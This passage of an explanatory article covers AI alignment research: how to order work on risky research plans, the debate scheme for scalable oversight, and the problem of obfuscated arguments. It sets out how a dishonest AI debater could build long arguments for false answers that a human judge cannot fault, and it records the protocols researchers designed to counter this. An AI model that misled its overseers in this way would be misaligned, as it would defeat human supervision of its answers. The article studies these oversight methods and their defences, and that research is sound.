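# When the hardest subproblem changed an AI alignment research programme: debate, eliciting latent knowledge, and MIRI

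## Research plans that need every part to work

AI alignment is the branch of AI research aimed at making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. An alignment agenda is a research plan made up of a proposed method for doing this and the problems researchers would have to solve before the method worked.

Many agendas start from the difficulty of supervising AI models. Developers train models partly by having people compare or grade their answers, then pushing the models towards the answers people preferred. This works only as well as the grading does. Most readers can tell a helpful summary from a useless one, but few can check ten thousand lines of code or a long proof in an unfamiliar field. A model trained on the approval of people who cannot check its work may learn to produce work that merely looks right to them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising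 AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly.

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a demanding goal in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. For everything the model knows, she wanted either a way to extract that knowledge or an overseer who knows it too. Such an overseer could ask whether a plan was deceptive and get a usable answer. Barnes thought meeting this goal would be enough for safety, but she was less sure that it was necessary and hoped it was not.

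The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into small ones. For example, the question of where to go on holiday becomes questions about flight prices, climates and passports. A model learns to imitate how the person answers the small questions. The person then uses that model to help answer harder questions, a second model learns to imitate the two working together, and the cycle repeats.

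This scheme can give trustworthy answers to hard questions only if the questions break up into pieces a person can handle and errors don't pile up as one model imitates another. The scheme fails if either condition is not met. A research plan that achieves its aim only if every part succeeds is a conjunctive agenda, named after the conjunction in logic, which is true only if all its clauses are. The doubtful part of such an agenda is the one researchers judge most likely to be impossible.

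### In what order to test the parts

In an undated essay, *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes how he used to start projects with the easy parts, which he already knew how to do. When he reached the hard part, he would meet an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan. The finished parts were mostly wasted, because he could not just swap in a different hard part and had to rethink the entire structure. If he had begun with the hard part, he would have lost only the time he spent on it.

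An invented case gives an idea of how much is at stake. Suppose a plan has three independent parts, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Each takes two years to test, and the team stops at the first failure. The whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, whatever the order. The expected time is another matter. A team that starts with the 0.2 part spends two years for certain, two more with probability 0.2, and a final two with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16:

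2 + (0.2 × 2) + (0.16 × 2) = 2.72 years.

A team that starts with the easiest part and works up should expect to spend

2 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.72 × 2) = 5.24 years,

which is nearly twice as long for the same chance of success.

So far this supports a simple maxim, hardest first. But now let the hard part take twenty years to test instead of two.

| Order of testing | Hard part takes 2 years | Hard part takes 20 years |
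|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.8, then 0.9 | 2.72 | 20.72 |
| 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.2 | 5.24 | 18.20 |
| 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.2 | 5.04 | 18.00 |

Testing the hardest part first is now the worst of the three orders. The two quick tests take at most four years in total, and 28 per cent of the time they show that the plan fails before the team has committed two decades to it. No order helps very much when the doubtful part is also by far the slowest. The best order in the table beats the worst by only 13 per cent in this second case, down from 48 per cent in the first.

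The general rule is to divide the time needed to test each part by its chance of failure, then test the parts in order from the lowest ratio to the highest. If every part takes two years to test, the ratios are 2/0.8 = 2.5 for the hard part, 2/0.2 = 10 for the middle one and 2/0.1 = 20 for the easiest. If the hard part takes twenty years instead, its ratio rises to 25 and it goes last. With the other two parts still at two years each, the hard part should go first if testing it takes less than eight years, and last if it takes more than sixteen.

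The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring parts, *i* and *j*. Each part takes time *c* to test, succeeds with probability *p* and fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Testing *i* first takes *c*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ*c*ⱼ on average, and testing *j* first takes *c*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ*c*ᵢ. The first sum is smaller exactly when *c*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ is smaller than *c*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ. Swapping the two doesn't affect the time spent on later parts, because the team reaches those only if both *i* and *j* succeed. So if a sequence breaks the rule, the team can save time by swapping a neighbouring pair that is out of order.

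The rule comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, armies and other organisations. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the problem to 1959, when Price asked for the cheapest order in which to run a series of acceptance tests on an item, given that the inspector rejects the item at the first test it fails. Price solved it by calculating the cost of every possible order and picking the lowest. Mitten then proved that sorting the tests by cost divided by probability of rejection gives the cheapest order directly. Ünlüyurt (2025), in the literature review *Sequential testing problem*, credits the result to a 1972 paper by Butterworth. Mitten seems to have the better claim, because Grieshop's thesis, dated January 1972, already reports his proof.

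Grieshop, who studied basic training in the US Army, judged a training system by its expected cost per successful trainee. The same measure is useful for research plans. In the two-year example, doing the hardest parts first takes 2.72/0.144, or about 19, years of work per successful plan, and doing the easiest parts first takes about 36. A group willing to spend up to thirty years of work per success should therefore take on the plan only if it does the hardest parts first.

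### What the rule assumes

Inspecting a manufactured item differs from research in several ways, and each of them strains an assumption behind the rule.

The rule assumes that a test gives a clear verdict. *Reliability diagnostic strategies for series systems under imperfect testing* (1987) instead allows for tests that pass a faulty component or fail a sound one, and uses a heuristic to order the tests. Research has both kinds of error, but it can also produce an inconclusive result, which inspectors rarely face. The team then has a partial result and an opinion about whether another year of work would help.

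The best order also depends on when a team learns that a task has failed. Coolen, Wei and colleagues, in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, model research-and-development projects that pay only if every module succeeds. They assume, as the worked example did, that a team learns the outcome of an activity only when it ends. Steinhardt compares a thirty-minute task that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If failure shows only at the end, the short task should come first. If failure can show at any minute, at a constant rate, the long task should come first by a small margin, because a task that is likely to fail will then probably fail early.

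Under this second assumption, the best order for the twenty-year example puts the doubtful part second instead of last, and the expected time falls from eighteen years to about ten. A part that would take two decades to complete may take far less time to rule out. Steinhardt advises looking for easily obtained evidence about whether each component is feasible before completing any of them. In mathematics this often means looking for a counterexample.

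The rule also requires a list of independent parts. An inspector has such a list, but researchers have to write their own, and the parts tend to overlap. Steinhardt notes that the strength of a mathematical bound from one step may determine how hard the next step is, and that some experiments give no signal until several pieces are right at once. In those cases, researchers cannot test the doubtful part alone at any stage.

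Price's problem also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of passing any later one. Ünlüyurt reports that without independence, finding the best order is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. A research group with a three-part plan has only six orders to compare, but to compare them it would need to know how the parts depend on each other. For example, two parts of an agenda may rest on the same unproved assumption about how neural networks store information, and so be likely to fail together. Testing the easier part first would then also give evidence about the harder one, which the simple ratio does not take into account.

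Finally, the rule gives partial results no value. In Coolen and colleagues' model, the payoff arrives only when all the modules have succeeded. But an abandoned research programme may leave behind theorems, software and trained people. The more the easy parts are worth on their own, the less a team loses by starting with them. A project can also survive a failure. In the same model, a module can contain several alternative activities, and it fails only when all of them have failed. Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, similarly let an inspector send an item back for rework.

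With other realistic additions, the simple rule no longer works at all. *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (De Reyck and Leus, 2008) shows that finding the best schedule becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) once money received later is counted as worth less.

The rule is proven for an idealised case, but there is less evidence that it works in practice, and Ünlüyurt remarks that application papers using real data are quite rare. The probabilities in an alignment agenda are guesses, often made by the people who chose the agenda. Some conclusions hold even when the guesses are bad. In the twenty-year example, when failure shows only at the end, even a hard part that was certain to fail would have a ratio of 20/1 = 20, level with the easiest part and still behind the middle one. Other conclusions do depend on the guesses, and an estimate of the time a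 test will take can matter as much as an estimate of its outcome.

### Four reasons for stopping

In the worked example, the team stops at the first failure. In research, "it failed" can mean at least four different things, and what other people can reasonably conclude depends on which one is meant.

Even a proof of impossibility, the strongest kind of negative result, applies only under its assumptions. Steinhardt points out that a counterexample to an intermediate step rules out the technique that relied on that step. The theorem it was meant to prove may still be true, and another technique may prove it.

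More often, a team has met an obstacle that it does not know how to get round. Barnes described sorting the problems in her own work into those that a change of rules would fix and those that it would not. She was pessimistic about one problem of the second kind, but added that her group had not firmly established it by experiment. Evidence of this sort depends on who has looked for a fix and for how long, and one new idea can overturn it.

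A team may also stop because progress is too slow for a deadline. In the twenty-year example, a fully successful plan takes twenty-four years, so a team that needs the result within fifteen has reason not to start, even if it is confident that every part would work. A team that expects a later deadline, or can put more people on the problem, may reasonably carry on.

The weakest reason to abandon an idea is a failed attempt that did not test the idea itself. If an approach has three steps that depend on each other and ten ways of doing each, it has a thousand versions, and a team that has tried two has learned very little about the rest. It learns much more if it finds out why those two failed and sees that the others would fail for the same reason. Steinhardt argues that losing enthusiasm after a few disappointments does not rule an idea out, though it is a good reason to look for an argument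 that would.

These distinctions matter most to people outside the team, who have to decide whether to resume work on the problem. They may ignore an open problem if they take "we found no fix" to mean "there is no fix", or spend years rediscovering an impossibility result if they mistake it for a failed attempt.

Judgements of this sort shaped three episodes in alignment research. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI developed debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. They ran into obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false conclusions in which neither debater can locate the faulty step. Between 2021 and 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, narrowed its work from eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, to a theory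 of non-rigorous mathematical arguments, and then to estimating the outputs of neural networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached negative verdicts on two of its own programmes. The first, in 2020, was on largely unpublished research that it had begun in 2017. The second, in 2024, was on agent foundations, its mathematical work on what it means for a reasoner inside the world to believe, decide and trust its successors.

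## What debate promised and what its human experiments found

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for two AI models and a human judge. Both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most true and useful things. Training repeats this game many times and reinforces whatever wins. Afterwards, a model can answer without a debate, because training should have favoured answers that would survive one.

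All this depends on the paper's explicit claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether that holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. The points and counterpoints on a hard question form a branching tree far too big to show to anyone. But each debater steers towards the other's weakest point, so the one path two strong opponents choose is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can watch two champions play on from there and count the score at the end.

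### How much a weak judge could supervise

To estimate how far this might go, the paper uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Exponential time grows much faster and can double with every symbol added to the question.

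On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class known as P. If a model may hand the judge a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. In symbols, the answer to question *q* is yes if

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

that is, if some *x* exists that makes the judge *H* accept. Now let a second model reply. The first model wins only if it has a statement that survives every possible reply *y*:

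∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in many board games, as well as simulations that run for an exponential number of steps.

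Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Alice gives a count for the whole range and one for its lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the faulty part, and after a hundred rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction and then test that number.

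But Bob has to know which half is wrong. In the paper's proof he always does, because the debaters have unlimited computing power. If he had to guess, and Alice had overstated the total by one, his chance of reaching the error would be one in 2¹⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also anticipated this problem for simulations that involve chance events, where they thought realistic debaters probably could not learn the protocol.

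*AI safety via debate* also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. In an informal game, people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie.

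In both games the debaters could see the whole image, so an honest debater always had the facts. Neither game tested what happens when an honest debater knows the opponent is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

### Debates between people

Language models were still too weak to debate in ordinary English, so a team at OpenAI tested debate with people instead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. People who knew a good deal of physics stood in for the models, and people who knew little stood in for the human overseer. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

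The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The team wanted questions the debaters understood, not just ones whose answers they had looked up. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what the toy does, but none of the debaters could find a good explanation of why.

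At first the team planned to show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It would compare their accuracy with that of judges who had no information and judges who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. Debates still did not work reliably with better judges, even when clever, motivated people spent about an hour on them.

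The team then set a simpler target of having judges find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. To reach it, the researchers mostly debated among themselves, looked for ways to cheat, and changed the rules when they found one.

A dishonest debater's easiest tactic was evasion. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked about ice of uneven density, and the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question back. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each debater made a few short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round covered just one of the disputed claims. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

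This made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still combine true claims into a misleading argument. An honest debater had to attack one of the claims, and none of them was false. So the team also let debaters challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when in fact there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The first part is true, but the second is true only if "between" includes 5 itself, which counts 5 twice. The debater can include 5 if the opponent attacks the second part, and leave it out if the opponent attacks the addition. The same problem was less obvious with the icebergs, where "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it.

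The team responded by adding cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it cannot tailor its answer to the attack. If the copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction, and if they all agree, the opponent knows which part to attack. Nobody can copy a person mid-debate, so the team devised substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room and later answers after reading only the earlier part of the transcript.

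Cross-examination also improved the theoretical result. An ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because the judge must be able to read the whole record. With cross-examination, a debater in effect commits to an enormous document that nobody ever writes out, and the opponent can ask about any line of it. According to Barnes and colleagues, this extends debate to NEXP, the class of questions where a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. The result still assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

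The team also made smaller repairs. Debaters could prolong a debate indefinitely by returning to the same point, so the rules deducted part of their score for choosing where to go next. A debater who claimed 99.99 per cent certainty would win 98 per cent of the time against an honest one who claimed 98 per cent, so the team changed the scoring to penalise overconfidence. It also screened the paid judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

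There are no published win rates, and the 90 per cent figure was a target. The evidence in the team's reports consists of examples, excerpts from debates and diagrams of arguments. These show that a tactic exists, but not how often it beats an honest opponent or whether judges did better under the final rules than under the first ones.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

One fault had already appeared in the 2019 work, under the name of the long computation problem. Barnes had been playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the other side:

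1. Where a fluid flows faster, its pressure is lower (Bernoulli's principle).
2. The principle therefore suggests that the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. So one pipe squirts further than the other.

Each step sounds like something from a textbook. Barnes was fairly sure that the conclusion was wrong, but she could not say where the argument failed. The honest side could have appealed to the perpetual motion machine, and a judge might well have found that convincing. But the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate was meant to avoid by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

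In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that obfuscated arguments were a general problem and that they had no fix for it. They define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is false. A small number of faulty steps make it invalid, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too long for a simple search to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

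They also describe how to build one. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, defending each point in the same way.

The recipe can be stated exactly in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as not, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If *A* is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. The debater then splits each assertion in two using another even-odds statement. Exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely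 to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions. A judge who checks fifty of them at random will find the false one about 5 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano drew the physics arguments as similar trees, for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One tree has the dishonest answer "It speeds up" at the top. Below it are two subquestions, and the dishonest answers to them, both "yes", are together supposed to imply the top answer. Each of those two answers rests on further subquestions, and so on down. The argument fails if any answer does not follow from the ones below it, or if some dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one. At the early branches, Barnes and Christiano could not see which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than to check every node. As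 far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

Their simplest illustration, which they admit is weak, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The debaters argue about whether this number is prime. The honest debater applies a quick test which shows that it is not, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater chooses some number *X* and claims that no prime factor is smaller than *X* and that none is larger. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor RSA-2048. When the honest debater objects that one of the claims must be false without saying which, the dishonest debater can reply that the proof about the test must also contain an error that is hard to locate.

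Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, it probably has none, whereas failing to find the factors means very little. Barnes also pointed out to Filan that the proof is fairly short, and one reader of the post asked why the judge could not check all of it.

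The honest debater has no such explanation for an obfuscated physics argument. Honest arguments can be long too, and a single error in the wrong place can invalidate them. Barnes and Christiano drew up one that had about thirty nodes with less than half of it written out. The widest gap between the two sides at the ends of its branches was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side.

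So the judge sees much the same thing whichever side is right. One debater says that a complicated argument is sound, and the other says that it contains a mistake but cannot point to it. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and nearly every step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

### Did the obstacle justify a change of course?

Barnes and Christiano concluded that they should work on something else. Their case has four premises:

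- Real debaters have limited computing power.
- Dishonest debaters can build obfuscated arguments for many false answers.
- Judges cannot tell these from honest arguments, even with the honest debater's help.
- Many important decisions depend on arguments large enough for this to matter.

The team knew that computing power is limited, but it hoped that a capable model might have a compact way of representing a problem that would take exponentially many steps to spell out for a human. Debate would then let the model explain only the parts that its opponent challenged. Obfuscated arguments threaten this hope because the model's compact understanding may not help it find an error in an argument with a different structure. Similarly, a physicist may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the error in fifty pages of someone else's reasoning.

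There is less evidence that dishonest debaters can do this in general. The evidence comes from a few people working on one kind of question. A reader of the post asked whether the finding was peculiar to physics and whether other experts had tried to find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano replied that they had not tested this systematically and would be excited if somebody did. Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments and found them convincing.

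A proper experiment might not have settled the matter either. Barnes thought that if people failed to construct good obfuscated arguments, this would be only weak evidence that models would fail too, because people do not usually think in that way and a model trained to win debates would get plenty of practice. This is reasonable, but it means that an experiment on people could support the premise more easily than refute it.

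The reader who asked about physics also suggested that the honest debater could tell the judge when an argument looks obfuscated, and the authors agreed that this was the obvious next step. They worried that the honest debater's reasons might be impossible to explain. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach is making a problem messier than it needs to be, but this feeling comes from having solved many problems, and a judge who has not solved them cannot check it. Barnes said that in mechanics she might be suspicious if someone argued from forces when an argument from energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

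The premise about judges, probably the weakest of the four, is a claim about which reasons people can put into words, and how often they can do so is unknown. In the RSA example, the honest debater can explain why a real mistake would have come to light, which removes the obstacle. The team had not found an explanation of that kind for the physics questions, but that is far from showing that none exists.

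Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that the honest debater could quote any unsupported passage. The authors agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. This version of debate reaches only the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE.

The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, provides a complete proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins to decide where to look. Similarly, an honest debater who has no idea where the flaw is can do no better than choose at random at every branch. Coin tosses could therefore replace that debater, leaving one written argument and some random checks.

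| Who argues before the polynomial-time judge | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nobody | P |
| One model that supplies evidence | NP |
| Two models with unlimited computing power | PSPACE |
| The same two models, with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Two models limited to polynomial time | MA |

In theory this is a very large loss. MA contains NP, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two are the same, so a second debater would add little or nothing to what a judge can do with one model's evidence. The loss is smaller in practice, because developers can train a model to imitate a human checker and have it read the arguments. Debate might then still verify arguments too large for people to follow unaided, provided they are small compared with the computing power used in training.

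The MA limit is also less firmly established than the PSPACE theorem. Barnes told Filan that the equivalence is fairly straightforward when every step of an argument must be correct, but less clear when an argument offers alternative routes to its conclusion. She said the team had found the proofs difficult, and she was not sure they had got everything right.

Barnes and Christiano say they believe the remaining premise, about important decisions. Their one supporting consideration is that experts often have good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This seems right, and most people who have consulted a doctor or a mechanic will recognise it. But it doesn't show how many of those arguments are fragile as well as long.

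How well random checks work depends heavily on how fragile the argument is. If a single faulty step ruins a thousand-step argument, fifty random checks will find that step 5 per cent of the time. If the argument fails only when at least a hundred steps are faulty, the same number of checks will find a faulty step in a failed argument more than 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano allow for this by exempting robust arguments from their conclusion, but they do not estimate how many important decisions could rest on such arguments.

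If all four premises are true, debate under the 2020 rules cannot supervise everything a model knows, but another version of debate might. Among the reasons for stopping in the previous section, this is an obstacle that a team does not know how to get round. Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or they could find a way to trust what models learn from data without verifying it through debate each time. The obstacle is a reason to pursue either one. Choosing the second was a judgement about which was more promising, and the post contains little argument for it.

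### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano turned to an idea of Christiano's called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. It deals with knowledge that comes from experience instead of step-by-step reasoning. For example, a model may favour arguments from energy simply because they worked well throughout its training. To justify this in a debate, it would have to defend claims about how those arguments performed on millions of examples, which it has no reason to remember.

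*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the familiar difficulty that developers can train a model only on questions people can answer, but want to trust its answers to other questions too. To explain the proposed remedy to Filan, Barnes used the example of training data in which every photograph of a husky has snow in the background. A model trained in the usual way may learn to label any photograph with snow "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

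Learning the prior would instead search for a written guide to dog breeds. It would score each candidate guide *z* in two ways. People who know what dogs are, but know nothing about breeds, judge how plausible the guide is before they see any labels. They then use it to label the training photographs. In the usual notation of probability, the search looks for the guide that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*),

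where the first term is the human judgement of plausibility and the sum measures how well people who follow the guide predict the correct label *y*ᵢ for each photograph *x*ᵢ. A guide that defines huskies by snow would do well on the training photographs but badly on plausibility, because people know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the weather. Once the search has found a good guide, people use it to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

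This could help with obfuscated arguments. For example, if the guide recorded that arguments from energy are usually more reliable in physics than arguments from forces, an honest debater could cite it to a judge with no intuition for physics.

But a guide to everything a large model knows would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need debate or amplification to assess it. That brings back the question of whether those methods can handle large arguments. The guide would also have to make sense to people while being about as easy to optimise as a neural network. And a guide that consisted only of the instruction "copy the answers of this neural network" would fit the training data extremely well without explaining anything. Barnes said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. A later commentary, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, also describes Christiano's idea as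 ambitious but very high-level, with many details left open.

The team replaced a method that had a known fault with one that did not yet exist. That can be sensible if the fault is fatal, but it is harder to justify if the fault might have been repairable. The team had not established whether it could be repaired.

### What happened to amplification, and what the episode cost

The same obstacle affects amplification. If a person breaks a question into smaller ones that the model cannot answer, the final answer may be wrong, and people cannot always tell such a breakdown from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions. Barnes and Christiano made this point in reply to a comment and planned a separate post about it.

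A later reader could not find that post and asked whether the problem was the main reason interest in amplification seemed to have declined so much over three years, but nobody answered. The problem may well have contributed, but nobody has said publicly that it did. In April 2021 Barnes still expected the method eventually used to look more like amplification than debate. She and Christiano had studied debate mainly because it was easier to try out on people. Testing an amplification tree with thirty nodes takes thirty people, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

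The project used modest resources. About two and a half years passed between the original proposal and the December 2020 post, and the human experiments took up roughly the last eighteen months. The 2019 report lists four main researchers and the 2020 post lists two, with substantial help from a handful of others and some paid contractors. No figure for hours or money has been published. The larger loss was the hope that debate could verify any answer with an argument that people could follow one step at a time, however long it was. Researchers still had the rules for structured debate and cross-examination, and a clear description of the problem for other people to work on.

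The obstacle, rather than people leaving, accounts for the team's choice of a new problem. The 2020 post already names learning the prior as the new direction and gives the obstacle as the reason. Barnes also told Filan that the team had seen enough to be convinced of the limitation and decided to move on. By April 2021 Barnes had moved to general safety strategy at OpenAI, and Christiano was starting ARC, which went on to study eliciting latent knowledge. Irving, a main researcher in 2019, appears in the 2020 post only among those thanked for feedback. These departures may help to explain why nobody at OpenAI stayed to run the experiment that Barnes said was still worth doing.

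Research on debate continued elsewhere. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic that built on the 2018 proposal. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol in which the honest debater needs only limited computing time.

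## Whether later debate protocols remove the obstacle

Theorists took about three years to turn the obstacle into a precise mathematical problem. In November 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then all at Google DeepMind, published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power and looked for "doubly-efficient" rules, under which the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem and the human judge does far less.

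### Writing out the whole argument

In their model, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in a single step. A task is a set of instructions that can call on this oracle. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, so someone has to judge which flaws are clear, and a full review would need a great many of these judgements.

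In the simplest protocol, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. When a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice gains nothing by obfuscating, because Bob can predict human judgements as well as she can and checks every line.

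People do not always agree, so the paper also covers a judge whose answers vary at random. Alice then states how likely a person is to say yes at each step, and the judge tests a disputed figure by sampling people's answers. This version requires that shifting all those probabilities by up to δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*² rather than with the length of the task, and the saving disappears once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the judge would need about twenty million sampled answers to settle one step using the constants printed in the protocol. However, the proof is about how the number of judgements grows, and its constants don't indicate how many a practical version would need.

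Alice, the honest debater, may find her answer in any way she likes, but she then has the demanding task of writing out a complete argument that people could check line by line, given enough time. Debate could already handle roughly these arguments under the MA limit, and the new protocol makes them much easier to judge. It doesn't help a model that has learned a useful rule of thumb from millions of training examples and would need an argument as long as its training data to justify the rule.

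### Why recursion brings the problem back

The obvious remedy is to write out only the disputed parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, analyses this idea by adding a second oracle that represents what the debaters know. This oracle can answer some questions that the human oracle cannot, and each of its answers expands into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

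For example, suppose Alice's own reasoning takes a thousand steps, and each expands into a thousand human-sized ones. A full transcript would have a million steps. In a two-stage debate, Alice writes out her own thousand steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes two thousand steps in all. The saving grows with more stages.

The scheme fails because the debaters' oracle can also answer "I don't know". Alice can build an argument entirely from questions that neither debater can answer, and assert an answer to each. If exactly one assertion is false, Bob can't tell which and must check them all, which eliminates the saving. The factoring example from 2020 has this form if Alice divides the possible factors into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

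The follow-up proposes that Bob secretly choose two large primes and show their product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If this copy also claims to know which intervals contain no factors, Bob can use the primes to show that it is bluffing.

This works only if Bob can make convincing problems to which he alone knows the answer, and sometimes he can't. In some cryptographic puzzles, for example, the solver must find an input that a scrambling function turns into a fixed output. Bob cannot prepare such a puzzle with a known solution, because finding any solution is as hard for him as for Alice. If he could choose the output, he could pick an input, scramble it and set the result as the target. A reader also objected that the fresh copy might just admit that it doesn't know. One of the researchers replied that they had no useful way to formalise when two problems are similar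 enough for that admission to count against Alice, and that a better protocol was coming.

### Letting the honest side be unsure

That protocol appeared in June 2025. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
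2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules combine these into a new probability for the whole claim and compare it with Bob's earlier one. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other.
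5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and the debate starts again from there.
6. When the claim is small enough, the human judge decides it. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with each round. Alice also gets a small opening reward, which increases with how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

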